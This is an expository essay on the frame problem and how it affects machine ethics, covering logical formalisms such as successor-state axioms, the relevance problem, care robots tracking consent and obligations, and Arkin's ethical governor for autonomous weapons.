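# The Frame Problem in Machine Ethics, and Whether Reactive Robots Escape It

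## What is the frame problem?

The term "frame problem" refers to two problems. The logical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for each unchanged fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of artificial intelligence (AI), described it in 1969 as a nuisance in writing logical axioms for robots. From the late 1970s, philosophers also used the name for a broader problem, which can be called the relevance problem. This is how any agent, human or machine, finds the few facts that bear on its situation without examining the countless facts that do not. In an unpublished 1985 note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy proposed keeping "frame problem" for the logical problem and finding a more descriptive name for the broader one.

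Both problems matter to machine ethics, the field that tries to build artificial moral agents. An artificial moral agent is a machine that by design takes moral considerations into account in what it does; the term implies neither consciousness nor responsibility. The philosopher James Moor, in a 2006 article on the difficulty of machine ethics, distinguished implicit ethical agents, which their designers have made safe in advance, from explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical considerations and reason about them. An autopilot is an implicit agent, since its engineers thought about the passengers' lives so that it need not. A program that weighs a patient's refusal of medicine against the harm of a missed dose is an explicit one. (Moor's scheme has two further kinds: machines whose use merely has ethical consequences, and full ethical agents, such as ordinary adults, who have consciousness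 and free will.)

An explicit agent faces the frame problem because it reasons from a description of its situation, and its own actions keep making that description outdated. Some roboticists, most notably Rodney Brooks, have built machines that act on current sensing and keep no such description, so they might avoid the problem altogether. Whether they do depends on whether a machine needs a stored model of the world and on how it comes to attend to what matters morally. These two questions are easily confused.

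### The logical frame problem

Logic-based AI gives a robot its knowledge as a set of formulas, from which the robot deduces what will be true after it acts. Facts whose truth can change over time, such as "the cup is on the table", are fluents. An illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* needs only two actions, painting and moving, with one effect axiom for each:

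- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Suppose that object A is red and stands in the house, and that a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that a blue object now stands in the garden. The axioms license only half of this. They entail that A is in the garden, and that A was blue directly after the painting, but not that A is still blue after the move. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every world that fits the premises, and one world that fits these premises is a world in which carrying things outdoors turns them red. To rule it out, the designer has to add frame axioms, which state what each action does not affect:

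- If x has colour c, then x still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, then x is still at p after Paint(x, c).

The number of frame axioms grows with the product of the number of actions and the number of fluents. A robot with only 20 actions and 50 fluents has 20 × 50 = 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 of those pairs are effects, and the remaining 960 are non-effects that each need a frame axiom. A twenty-first action would add two effects and 48 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides on knowledge representation, put the total at about twice the full product, or some 2,000 axioms here, because each fluent needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

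Frame axioms can also be wrong. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives an example from a toy world of blocks. Lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear, but an axiom stating that it always does is false if removing B causes block D to end up on C.

A designer would like to write one general rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. A rule with an open-ended list of exceptions must give up conclusions when exceptions are discovered, such as when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a reasoner may assume something by default and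 withdraw it later. In default logic, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter published in 1980, a single rule schema replaces all 960 frame axioms. If a fact holds now, and it is consistent to suppose that it still holds after the action, the reasoner concludes that it does.

In early 1985, McCarthy wrote that formalizing non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem. The following year, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, presented a short story that defeats the simple versions of such reasoning. *Frame Problem* (Lormand 1998) explains why. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, living creatures stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. Either Fred dies, or the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each outcome violates exactly one default, so a logic that only minimizes change cannot prefer the sensible one.

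Reiter's later solution, from 1991, stays inside classical logic. It replaces the effect axioms and frame axioms with one successor-state axiom for each fluent F:

F(do(a,s)) ≡ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and do(a,s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The formula γ⁺(a,s) covers every circumstance in which the action would make F true, and γ⁻(a,s) covers every circumstance in which it would make F false. The symbol ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, F holds after the action if and only if the action made it true, or it already held and the action did not make it false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, where the fluent is "broken", an object is broken after an action if and only if the action dropped it and it is fragile, or a bomb exploded next to it, or it was already broken and the action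 did not repair it.

A formula about changes can also imply what stays the same, because the designer assumes that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every effect on F. If F was false and is now true, γ⁺ must have held. It follows that if F was false and γ⁺ does not hold, F stays false, which is a frame axiom. In the example of the painted object, let F be "A is blue". Then γ⁺ is "the action paints A blue" and γ⁻ is "the action paints A some other colour". Moving A to the garden does neither, so both formulas are false, the axiom reduces to F(do(a,s)) ≡ F(s), and A is still blue. Similarly, waiting is not on the list of actions that unload the gun, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies.

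The robot with 50 fluents now needs 50 successor-state axioms instead of 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms. The new axioms are also fairly short, because the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent. With 40 effects spread over 50 fluents, that number averages less than one. A full theory also needs 20 axioms that state when each action is possible, and a set of axioms, which a program can generate, declaring that differently named actions are different actions. Adding a twenty-first action that affects two fluents means amending only two of the 50 successor-state axioms.

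The logical frame problem is largely solved, in the sense that several formalisms let a designer state non-effects briefly and draw the right conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and most logicians agree. Gryz doubts it, because the problem was supposed to be delaying thinking machines and they have not appeared. But this objection conflates the two problems, since solving a problem about axioms would not by itself produce a thinking machine. Lormand objects, more relevantly, that Reiter's approach replaces many small assumptions with a few very bold ones, such as that the designer knows every possible cause of a given kind of change. The basic version also requires actions with fixed, predictable outcomes. Reiter was open about such limits, and the title of his 1991 paper includes the qualification "(sometimes)" after "a simple solution".

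The frame problem is related to two others. The ramification problem is how to capture an action's indirect effects without listing them all by hand. The qualification problem is how to state the conditions under which an action succeeds, when endlessly many things could prevent it. McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem with a puzzle about crossing a river in a rowboat, in which solvers assume, without being told, that the boat has oars and no leak.

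### Keeping the description up to date

Stating briefly what stays the same does not make it easy to compute. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, illustrates the difference with a murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poison. To deduce her death from the poisoned milk, a program needs the fact that she was still alive after the pouring. A successor-state axiom supplies that fact, but only for that one step. The program must carry every other fact the proof needs through each intermediate situation separately. Thielscher proposes a different calculus, in which one axiom for each action updates the whole state at once.

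Most working programs use a cruder solution, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change only the stored facts that an action is known to alter and leave the rest as they are. Imagine a tea-making robot that stores what it knows as a long list of sentences, including where the cup and teapot are, the temperature, and the date. When it takes the cup from the cupboard, it updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard and nothing else. A robot with a small database could check every sentence instead, but one with anything like human knowledge could not do so every time it moved an arm.

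This is fast and usually good enough. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the database still places it in the cupboard. A programmer can patch the program so that contents travel with their containers, but then some other side effect will need a patch. The strategy depends on someone, in the tea robot's case the programmer, having already decided which changes are worth tracking. Making the robot faster does not explain how it could tell for itself that it had made all the revisions that matter.

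### The relevance problem

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this question with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along, and the bomb explodes. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 has just proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how many turns the wheels will make, when its time runs out. The third robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the door, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

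R1 is a sleeping-dog reasoner that ignored something it should have considered. R1D1 tries to consider everything and so never finishes. R2D1's failure is the most instructive, because labeling implications as relevant or irrelevant is the first remedy that comes to mind. To label an implication, the robot must first derive and examine it, which is the work the label was meant to save. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's remark that every axiom added to a deductive system permits more theorems, so axioms about relevance yield all the unwanted theorems plus statements that they are irrelevant. The robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first looking at it.

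Knowing more would not help the robots. Dennett argues this in reply to philosophers who have held that the frame problem is only the old problem of induction, the problem of what justifies our expectations about the future. He supposes that induction is solved and that R1D1 has a correct probability for every effect of everything it might do. R1D1 now believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the belief about the bomb matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among all its other beliefs before the bomb explodes.

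The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and argued that it is more than an engineering difficulty. On his account, some mental processes draw on a fixed and limited stock of information. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor 1985) gives the example of a blink. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. But when we decide what to believe, Fodor argued, information from any domain may turn out to be relevant, much as a finding in one scientific field can overturn a theory in another. We therefore can't set a limit in advance on what to consider. In the bomb example, Gryz points out that pulling out the wagon would be safe if it were −100 °C outside the room, cold enough to freeze the bomb. The safety of the plan would then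 depend on the temperature, which no sensible robot would have considered.

Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, doubts that ordinary thought is as open as this. He replies that Fodor has taken the achievements of the whole scientific community over millennia as the standard for one person's common sense. That is a fair point about how well people reason, but it does less to remove the puzzle, since people with even modest common sense consider a stray fact about the weather when the weather matters. Fast search doesn't remove the puzzle either. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the mystery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, is how a reasoner could ever have worked out that those were the things to look up.

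Fodor had a further objection, which concerns the law of inertia itself. He calls a particle a "fridgeon" at a given moment if and only if his refrigerator is running at that moment. When he switches the refrigerator off, he changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things as they were. The logic can handle this easily, since a single successor-state axiom covers all fridgeons. But Fodor asked what entitles us to leave such properties out of the description in the first place. The law of inertia holds only for a well-chosen vocabulary. Similarly, in Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, the emeralds we have seen support predictions only if we describe them as green rather than with a contrived colour word. Gryz replies, I think rightly, that the point can be made without inventing odd properties. The locations of elementary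 particles change all the time, and we leave them out of our plans because they make no difference to anything we do. Choosing a vocabulary is therefore another judgement of relevance.

Which facts matter to a robot depends on the context. When it takes a cup from the cupboard, what matters is that tea can now go into the cup if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write down which facts matter in each context, but Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that this leads to a regress. The robot can recognize its context only by picking out the relevant features of the scene, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which it must also recognize. For example, two dots in a drawing are eyes if the drawing is of a face, but one has to have seen the face already to take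 them for eyes. Rules do not obviously stop this regress, because each rule needs another to determine when it applies. A chess program avoids the regress because its programmer has fixed the set of relevant facts beforehand.

### Is good enough good enough?

The most natural reply is that people also overlook things. Novice chess players miss consequences that they had all the information to foresee, and people lock their keys in their cars. McDermott made a similar appeal to human error against the philosophers. Herbert Simon and others developed the idea of bounded rationality, on which a rational agent makes good use of limited time and computing power rather than considering everything. On this view, a robot needs rules of thumb that usually find enough of what matters, and it can then stop without a guarantee that it has missed nothing. Richard Samuels, in *Classical computationalism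 and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), likewise denies that relevance problems are grounds for abandoning the computational account of reasoning.

Fodor replied that this leaves the original question unanswered. Even if the robot may consider only some of what it knows, it still needs a way to decide which facts to consider. A rule of thumb that limits the search to relevant facts presupposes a way of telling which facts are relevant.

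Both sides are partly right. Bounded rationality does remove the need to consider every consequence, which R1D1 tried to do. But R1 was a bounded reasoner too. It considered a few consequences and acted in time, and it was blown up because it stopped in the wrong place. This leaves unexplained why people, despite their errors, mostly stop in a tolerable place. Perhaps a few simple cues trigger the right rule of thumb without any deliberation about which rule to use. This would stop Dreyfus's regress, though the cues would occasionally misfire, and it would not explain where the cues came from. Dennett discusses programs of roughly this kind, which respond to each situation using a stored stereotype of what normally happens in it. They did well when the world matched the stereotype. When it did not, they carried on regardless, like insects acting on instinct, until a designer added the missing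 case.

*Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to relevance that shifts with context. It reports Dreyfus's more radical conclusion that the problem stems in part from the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour, so the problem may dissolve if we give up that assumption. Dennett thought that everyone faced the problem. A person making a midnight snack would act differently on learning that the turkey was poisoned or the beer was explosive, so such information must be able to affect what the person does, and in time to matter, whether or not anything in the head resembles a list of sentences. A robot that stores no description of the world has a real chance of escaping the frame problem if Dreyfus is right, but if Dennett is right, it still has to be sensitive to facts like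 the turkey being poisoned.

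## What changes when the facts to be tracked are moral ones?

A robot that fetches a midnight snack should respond to the fact that the turkey is poisoned. In a shared house, it should also respond to the fact that the turkey belongs to someone else. Machine ethicists have mostly worked on the next step, in which a program takes a finished description of a moral problem and returns a permissible action. The computer scientist Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), argued that this step is not enough. Even with a perfect ethical reasoner, a robot has to turn camera images and background knowledge into the facts the reasoner needs, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. If the robot gets that fact wrong, the reasoner will give the wrong answer.

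### One rule in a room of soda cans

To isolate the problem, Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to topple a tower of soda cans unless its operator owns that tower. Any program can apply this rule perfectly, so if the robot does wrong, the fault must lie in the facts it started from. The room contains towers of several colours. The red one belongs to someone who is absent, the others belong to the operator, and the robot knows this.

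The first robot, M1, refuses the command to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans. M1 had the rule and information about who owned the tower, but nobody had given it the inference that driving forward destroys a tower in its path. It fails as R1 did in Dennett's bomb story, by missing an obvious consequence of its own movement.

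That inference is easy to add, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it, and each possibility needs another rule and perhaps better perception. The list grows quickly if the robot can also move, throw and repaint towers. Repainting is especially awkward because M1 identifies owners by colour. Painting the red tower green doesn't change who owns it, but M1 can no longer identify the owner.

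Even with a complete set of rules, M1 would still have to work out their consequences. It has four movement commands (straight, left, right and back), so there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible sequences of ten commands. A malicious operator needs only one that ends in the red tower without M1 predicting it. If M1 tries to check them all, it will be as paralysed as Dennett's later robots.

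### What the operator believes and wants

Briggs's next robots understand ordinary speech, so the operator can now cheat by lying to them. GI-1 (for "gullible idiot") believes whatever the operator says. When the operator says that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower in front of it is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down. GI-2 can test its own sensors and trusts them over the operator, so this trick fails. But when the operator says that the tower's owner has just given it away, GI-2 knocks it down.

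The second lie is harder to guard against. A robot can check a claim about colour by looking, but the tower would look the same whether or not its owner had given it away. The designer also can't tell the robot to ignore such claims, because people do transfer property by saying so.

GI/PS-1 (the added "PS" stands for "paranoid skeptic") stops believing the operator once it has received an unethical command. This prevents liars from fooling it but also makes it useless to honest users. Someone who mixes up the towers and gives the wrong order can't explain the mistake, because the robot won't believe the explanation. Briggs concludes that the robot must distinguish a malicious order from a mistaken one, and lists three things it would have to establish: that the operator knows the rule, realizes the command will destroy the protected tower, and still wants it carried out. The robot could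 ask, for example by objecting that going straight would knock down the red tower, and an honest operator would apologize. But a dishonest one could lie in reply, so the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own statements, and Briggs does not claim to know how to do this.

The soda-can room is a thought experiment. Briggs reports no trials or measurements, so the example shows how a robot with faultless ethics could go wrong, but not how often that would happen.

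### Updating, foreseeing and noticing

The robots in the room fail at different tasks. M1 fails at foreseeing, which means working out that a planned action has a morally significant side effect. GI-2 fails at updating, which means working out what moral facts have changed after someone acts or speaks. It records a change of ownership that never took place.

A machine must also notice that a situation has a moral side at all. Briggs's robots don't have to do this, because their one rule already specifies that towers and owners matter. Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, treats it as the first problem a machine has to solve. In one of Scheutz's hypothetical examples, a cat jumps onto a robot vacuum cleaner that has stopped. The cleaner starts moving, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The cleaner has safety features,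 but they cover only the dangers its designers thought of. It doesn't register that it has hurt anything, so it can't learn to avoid doing so again. Better motion prediction would not help by itself, since nothing would prompt the cleaner to make predictions about the cat.

### Facts that leave no mark on the room

Updating is the task closest to the original frame problem, and moral facts make it harder. Suppose a robot looks after Edith, an elderly woman who lives with her brother. At breakfast, Edith agrees that the robot may give her a painkiller at noon, film her exercises for the physiotherapist and open her post. The robot promises to wake her from her nap at three. During the morning, it moves her cup from the table to the sink, and Edith tells her brother he can keep her radio. Then she tells the robot, "Don't do anything for me today without asking."

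The cup's position is a physical fluent. It changed because something moved the cup, and the robot can check it by looking in the sink. The radio has a new owner but is still on the same shelf. Edith's last remark changed more than either of these events did, though nothing in the room moved. She withdrew her permission for the painkiller, the filming, the post and every small service the robot performs by habit. If she had kept quiet, the robot's cameras would have recorded the same kitchen. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing, in which two different situations produce the same observation.

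Reiter's successor-state axioms can handle this sort of change easily. Let Permits(x) mean that Edith permits the robot to do x without asking again:

Permits(x, do(a,s)) ≡ a = agree(x) ∨ (Permits(x,s) ∧ a ≠ withdraw(x) ∧ a ≠ withdraw_all)

Edith permits x after an action if and only if the action was her agreeing to x, or she already permitted x and the action was not her withdrawing that permission or all her permissions. The short clause about withdraw_all covers any number of permissions. In this respect permissions resemble Fodor's fridgeons, which change in vast numbers when a refrigerator is switched on or off. But a designer can leave fridgeons out of a robot's vocabulary, while a care robot has to keep track of permissions.

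It is hard to decide whether what Edith said was an instance of withdraw_all. She may have been joking, forgotten the painkiller, or meant to leave that arrangement alone. She surely did not mean that the robot should ask before calling an ambulance if she collapses. The axiom applies only once these questions are settled.

Moral facts can also change as indirect effects of other changes. If Edith's brother moves out, the robot may lose its permission to let him in at night, even though nobody has told it so. This is the ramification problem again. *Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus*, by Demolombe and Pozos Parra, brings such indirect effects and obligations into one formal theory. The designer still has to write down the constraint that links living in the house to being allowed to enter it.

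### Is inertia a safe default?

The common sense law of inertia is usually a reasonable assumption for ownership. Most things belong to the same person today as yesterday, and ownership normally changes through a definite event, such as a sale or a gift.

In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) prove a form of inertia for obligations, in which an obligation persists through every action except one that makes the required thing true. They divide actions into those that create an obligation, those that end one and those that do neither. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. Walking somewhere else leaves the obligation in place. Locking the door ends it but creates another, to notify a manager. They have legal software in mind, where paying a fine should settle the fine without affecting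 the payer's other contracts.

Ordinary obligations can end without being fulfilled, which the theorem does not allow. Suppose that at two o'clock Edith tells the robot not to bother waking her. The robot's promise to wake her lapses, but under the theorem it would still stand. A designer could add an action by which Edith releases the robot, but would then have to specify who can release whom from what. The theorem also fits poorly with duties to keep things as they are. If the robot has to keep the medicine cupboard locked overnight, it still has that duty after it turns the key.

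In fact, obligations persist in several different ways. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2025), in *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus*, give formal definitions of the main types, which are easy to illustrate with Edith's robot:

- A punctual obligation is in force only at one moment, such as a duty to announce itself on entering her bedroom.
- An achievement obligation is in force for a period, and doing the thing once is enough, as with bringing her a jug of water before lunch.
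- A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true for the whole period, as with the locked cupboard.
- A perdurant obligation outlasts its deadline. If the robot has to report a missed dose by noon and forgets, then at one o'clock it has already failed in its duty and must still make the report.

The robot therefore has to know what kind of obligation it has before it can tell how long to assume it lasts. The word "non-Markovian" in the title refers to another complication. In Reiter's solution, the effects of an action depend only on the facts that hold when the agent acts. Whether someone has broken a duty often depends on what happened earlier, so these definitions refer back to past situations. A designer can avoid this by storing the relevant history as extra fluents, such as "Edith has agreed to this", but must then foresee which parts of the past will matter.

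Inertia is most dangerous for consent. A robot that wrongly believes the cup is on the table discovers its mistake when its gripper closes on empty air, but if it wrongly believes that Edith still consents to filming, the camera works normally and gives no sign of the mistake. Consent can also run out without anyone withdrawing it. Edith agreed that the robot could film her exercises. If she stops halfway through and starts to cry, she has not withdrawn her consent, but it is doubtful that it covers what the camera is now recording.

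The opposite default, on which consent lapses unless Edith renews it, is also unsafe. The robot would interrupt her all day for permission, and it might withhold an injection she agreed to last week because she is now unconscious and can't agree again. A better rule would let refusals persist and permissions expire, sooner for intimate or risky things than for opening the post. Even this rule has exceptions, such as a refusal Edith gave in a fever. Inertia is justified for cups and teapots because they mostly stay put. For consent, the designer also has to make a moral judgement about which mistake would be worse.

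### What a moral agent knows

If Edith changes her mind while the robot is in another room, her consent has gone but the robot doesn't know it. The basic situation calculus describes what is true and has no way of describing what an agent knows. Robert Moore first brought knowledge into it in the 1980s. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque then worked out what became the standard account, in papers from 1993 and 2003, which Kelly and Pearce (2015), in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, summarize and extend. A new fluent, K(s′,s), means that an agent in situation s thinks that it might be in situation s′. The agent knows a fact φ if φ is true in every situation that it thinks it might be in:

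Knows(φ,s) means ∀s′ (K(s′,s) → φ[s′])

Here ∀s′ means "for every situation s′", the arrow means "if … then", and φ[s′] means that φ is true in s′. Suppose that the robot does not know whether Edith has already taken a painkiller. It considers two situations possible, one in which she has and one in which she has not. Looking in the pillbox rules out one of them. Washing a cup rules out neither, so the robot remains ignorant about the painkiller and keeps what it knew about everything that washing a cup doesn't affect. A single successor-state axiom for K produces all of this, so Reiter's solution to the frame problem carries over to knowledge. (The 2026 theory of obligation has the same structure. Something is obligatory if it is true in every situation in a certain set, but the set contains situations in which the agent's obligations are met.)

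Machine ethicists have used this account of knowledge to let moral choices depend on what an agent knows or could find out. In one of their examples, a self-driving car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It could swerve into a side road, where two other pedestrians it has not detected are crossing. The car can also sense the side road first. Sensing makes nobody safer by itself, but it lets the car compare one death with two before deciding whether to swerve.

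Scherl and Levesque's account assumes that every agent knows about every action when it occurs. But if Edith phones her doctor from the bedroom and withdraws her consent, her robot will not know. Kelly and Pearce drop the assumption that every action is known, so their agent considers possible every situation that fits what it has observed, including those in which any number of hidden actions have taken place. They also provide a method of automated reasoning for this theory, although one of its calculations may never finish.

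Dropping the assumption makes it hard for a robot to know that it has consent. Kelly and Pearce point out that an agent cannot claim to know a fact that a hidden action could have made false. If Edith can withdraw her consent out of the robot's hearing, the robot stops knowing that she consents almost as soon as she has given it. A robot that acted only on known consent would hardly ever act. One remedy is a household rule that a withdrawal counts only once Edith has told the robot. That might be acceptable for handling her post, but hardly for washing her.

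The other remedy is to let the robot act on beliefs it is not certain of. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes an extension by Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Levesque that gives each possible situation a weight, so that an agent can believe something to a degree. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that Edith withdraws a given consent without the robot noticing, and that she never reinstates it. After 30 days, the robot should believe that the consent still stands with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. This might be enough to open an advertising leaflet, but not to send a video of her to a stranger.

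These extensions help a robot with updating and can represent its uncertainty about side effects. They do little to help it notice relevant facts, because it can be uncertain only about fluents in its vocabulary. The vacuum cleaner in Scheutz's example has no fluent for the cat's fear, so it can't assign that fear a probability or decide to look for signs of it.

### Is this just common sense under another name?

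A sceptic might say that none of these problems is specifically moral. A robot needs only elementary physics to know that driving into a tower knocks it over, and elementary psychology to know that people sometimes lie. Briggs more or less agrees, calling the problems of machine ethics "nothing short of the general longstanding problems of AI", and sees no reason in principle why researchers could not solve them.

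The objection is largely right about foreseeing, since M1 needs the same knowledge of falling objects as any warehouse robot. The objection is also partly right about updating. A library's computer keeps track of loans and due dates without moral insight, although it does so by accepting only a few kinds of transaction. But the moral case adds two difficulties that make the usual ways of coping with limited common sense less effective.

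One change is that a robot can do wrong by doing nothing. An engineer who is unsure what a factory robot should do can often make it stop, but Scheutz shows why this does not work in general. A robot given a list of impermissible actions may respond by doing nothing, which can be just as wrong. If the designer adds doing nothing to the list, the robot will have no permissible option in some situations. In Scheutz's example, an elderly patient in severe pain asks a care robot for medicine. The robot knows that the medicine would be harmless, but it has orders to consult a remote supervisor first and the connection is down. It must either break the rule or leave the patient in pain.

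In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues, who also devised the self-driving car example, use the situation calculus to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. Their No New Harm principle rejects plans that introduce an avoidable harm. Their Remove Harm principle rejects plans that leave in place a harm the robot could have ended. They test both on a robot that can evacuate employees from a burning building, put out the fire or call the fire department. If the designer counts only the fire as a harm, No New Harm allows every plan, because the building was already burning, while Remove Harm allows only plans that begin with putting the fire out. If injuries count as well, No New Harm requires the robot to start with the evacuation, and no plan satisfies both principles. In each case the designer has to list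 the harmful facts in advance.

Omissions also make it harder for a robot to notice what matters. A robot that is about to go straight can check what going straight will do, but it has no similar starting point for working out what it is failing to do, because at any moment it is failing to do almost everything. Delay harmed Dennett's robots too, but they had come to the room for the battery, which gave them a reason to think about the wagon and what was on it. If Edith falls behind the sofa while her robot is washing up, that task gives it no reason to look there.

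The other difficulty is that some people have a motive to mislead the robot. The argument from bounded rationality was that a robot needs only rules of thumb that work most of the time. A rule that handles 999 cases in 1,000 is good if the cases arise by chance, but an operator who wants the red tower down will search for the remaining case and can then use it repeatedly. Spam filters and bank security systems also have opponents, but a bank can refuse every instruction that arrives without the right password. A care robot can't treat Edith and her brother that way, because what they say often determines what it is permitted to do.

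## What goes wrong when a robot reasons before it acts?

An engineer might try to make a robot ethical by adding a component that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known component of this kind, the ethical governor, for military robots. Other designs predict the results of several possible actions and compare them. These machines are explicit ethical agents, so if the frame problem affects any machines, it should affect these.

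### A governor for lethal force

Arkin's hypothesis was that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a governor that sits between a robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its weapons. (The name comes from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.) When the controller proposes to fire, the governor works through four stages:

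1. It gathers evidence. It turns sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks the evidence against a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation means a veto.
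3. It checks a list of obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one must positively require the attack, so an attack that is merely permissible also gets a veto.
4. It looks for a proportionate way to attack. It searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If it finds none that is acceptable, the robot holds its fire.

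The second and third stages amount to one logical test:

¬(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ)

Each p is the condition under which a prohibition applies, and each o is the condition under which an obligation applies. In one demonstration, a simulated drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the kill zone, and its controller proposes to attack them. One prohibition applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander. Arkin and colleagues tested the governor only in simulation, and Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use it.

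Two further components deal with responsibility and with mistakes. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility adviser. Before the mission, it requires the operator to read every obligation that could authorize lethal force, along with its justification, and tick a box to accept it. The adviser can also show how expert ethicists judged similar missions in the past. Only a human may override a prohibition, and whoever does so has to accept responsibility for it. The adviser is also meant to make clear who is responsible if the robot does wrong because of "some representational deficiency in the constraint set", for example because the rules leave out something that matters, but it does not help anyone find the omission beforehand.

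The other component is a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can detect with the damage it predicted. If the real damage is greater by more than a set margin, guilt goes up by

Guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β measures the harm as a weighted sum of four quantities, plus an amount that depends on operator input. The four quantities are friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, and civilian structural damage beyond what that importance allows. Each robot has its own threshold θ, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. Criticism from operators or friendly troops also raises the guilt total. As guilt accumulates, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive,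 and at a set maximum it loses them all. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

In the demonstration of this component, a drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties, and ground troops then report that two noncombatants have died. Suppose that each death adds 30 to β, a number invented for this example, and that θ and everything else in the sum are zero. The demonstration sets a at 0.75 and the maximum at 100, so guilt rises by 0.75 × 60 = 45. On a more important mission, with a at 0.25, the same two deaths would add only 15. The designers say that their own weights were also arbitrary.

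Guilt makes the robot more cautious after it causes a harm its designers listed. If the blast kills a herd of goats that a village depends on, none of the four quantities changes, and guilt stays the same unless someone complains.

### What the governor takes for granted

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that the governor leaves out the hardest part of the work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

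1. The governor decides by matching evidence against the conditions of an IF–THEN rule.
2. For the decision to be ethical, the evidence has to include whatever matters about the lethal consequences of this attack in this situation.
3. The rule provides no way of finding out what that is. It assumes that someone or something has already done so.
4. Finding it out means solving the relevance problem, at least approximately, because a battlefield has no fixed set of possibilities like that of a chess game.
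5. A machine that has not solved the problem can try to examine every possible consequence, in which case it freezes, like the later robots in Dennett's bomb story. Or it can act without doing so, in which case it is rash, like the first one, and will harm civilians or break the laws of war.
6. Human soldiers at least know when to stop thinking. So unless the problem is solved, the moral case for replacing them with machines is undermined.

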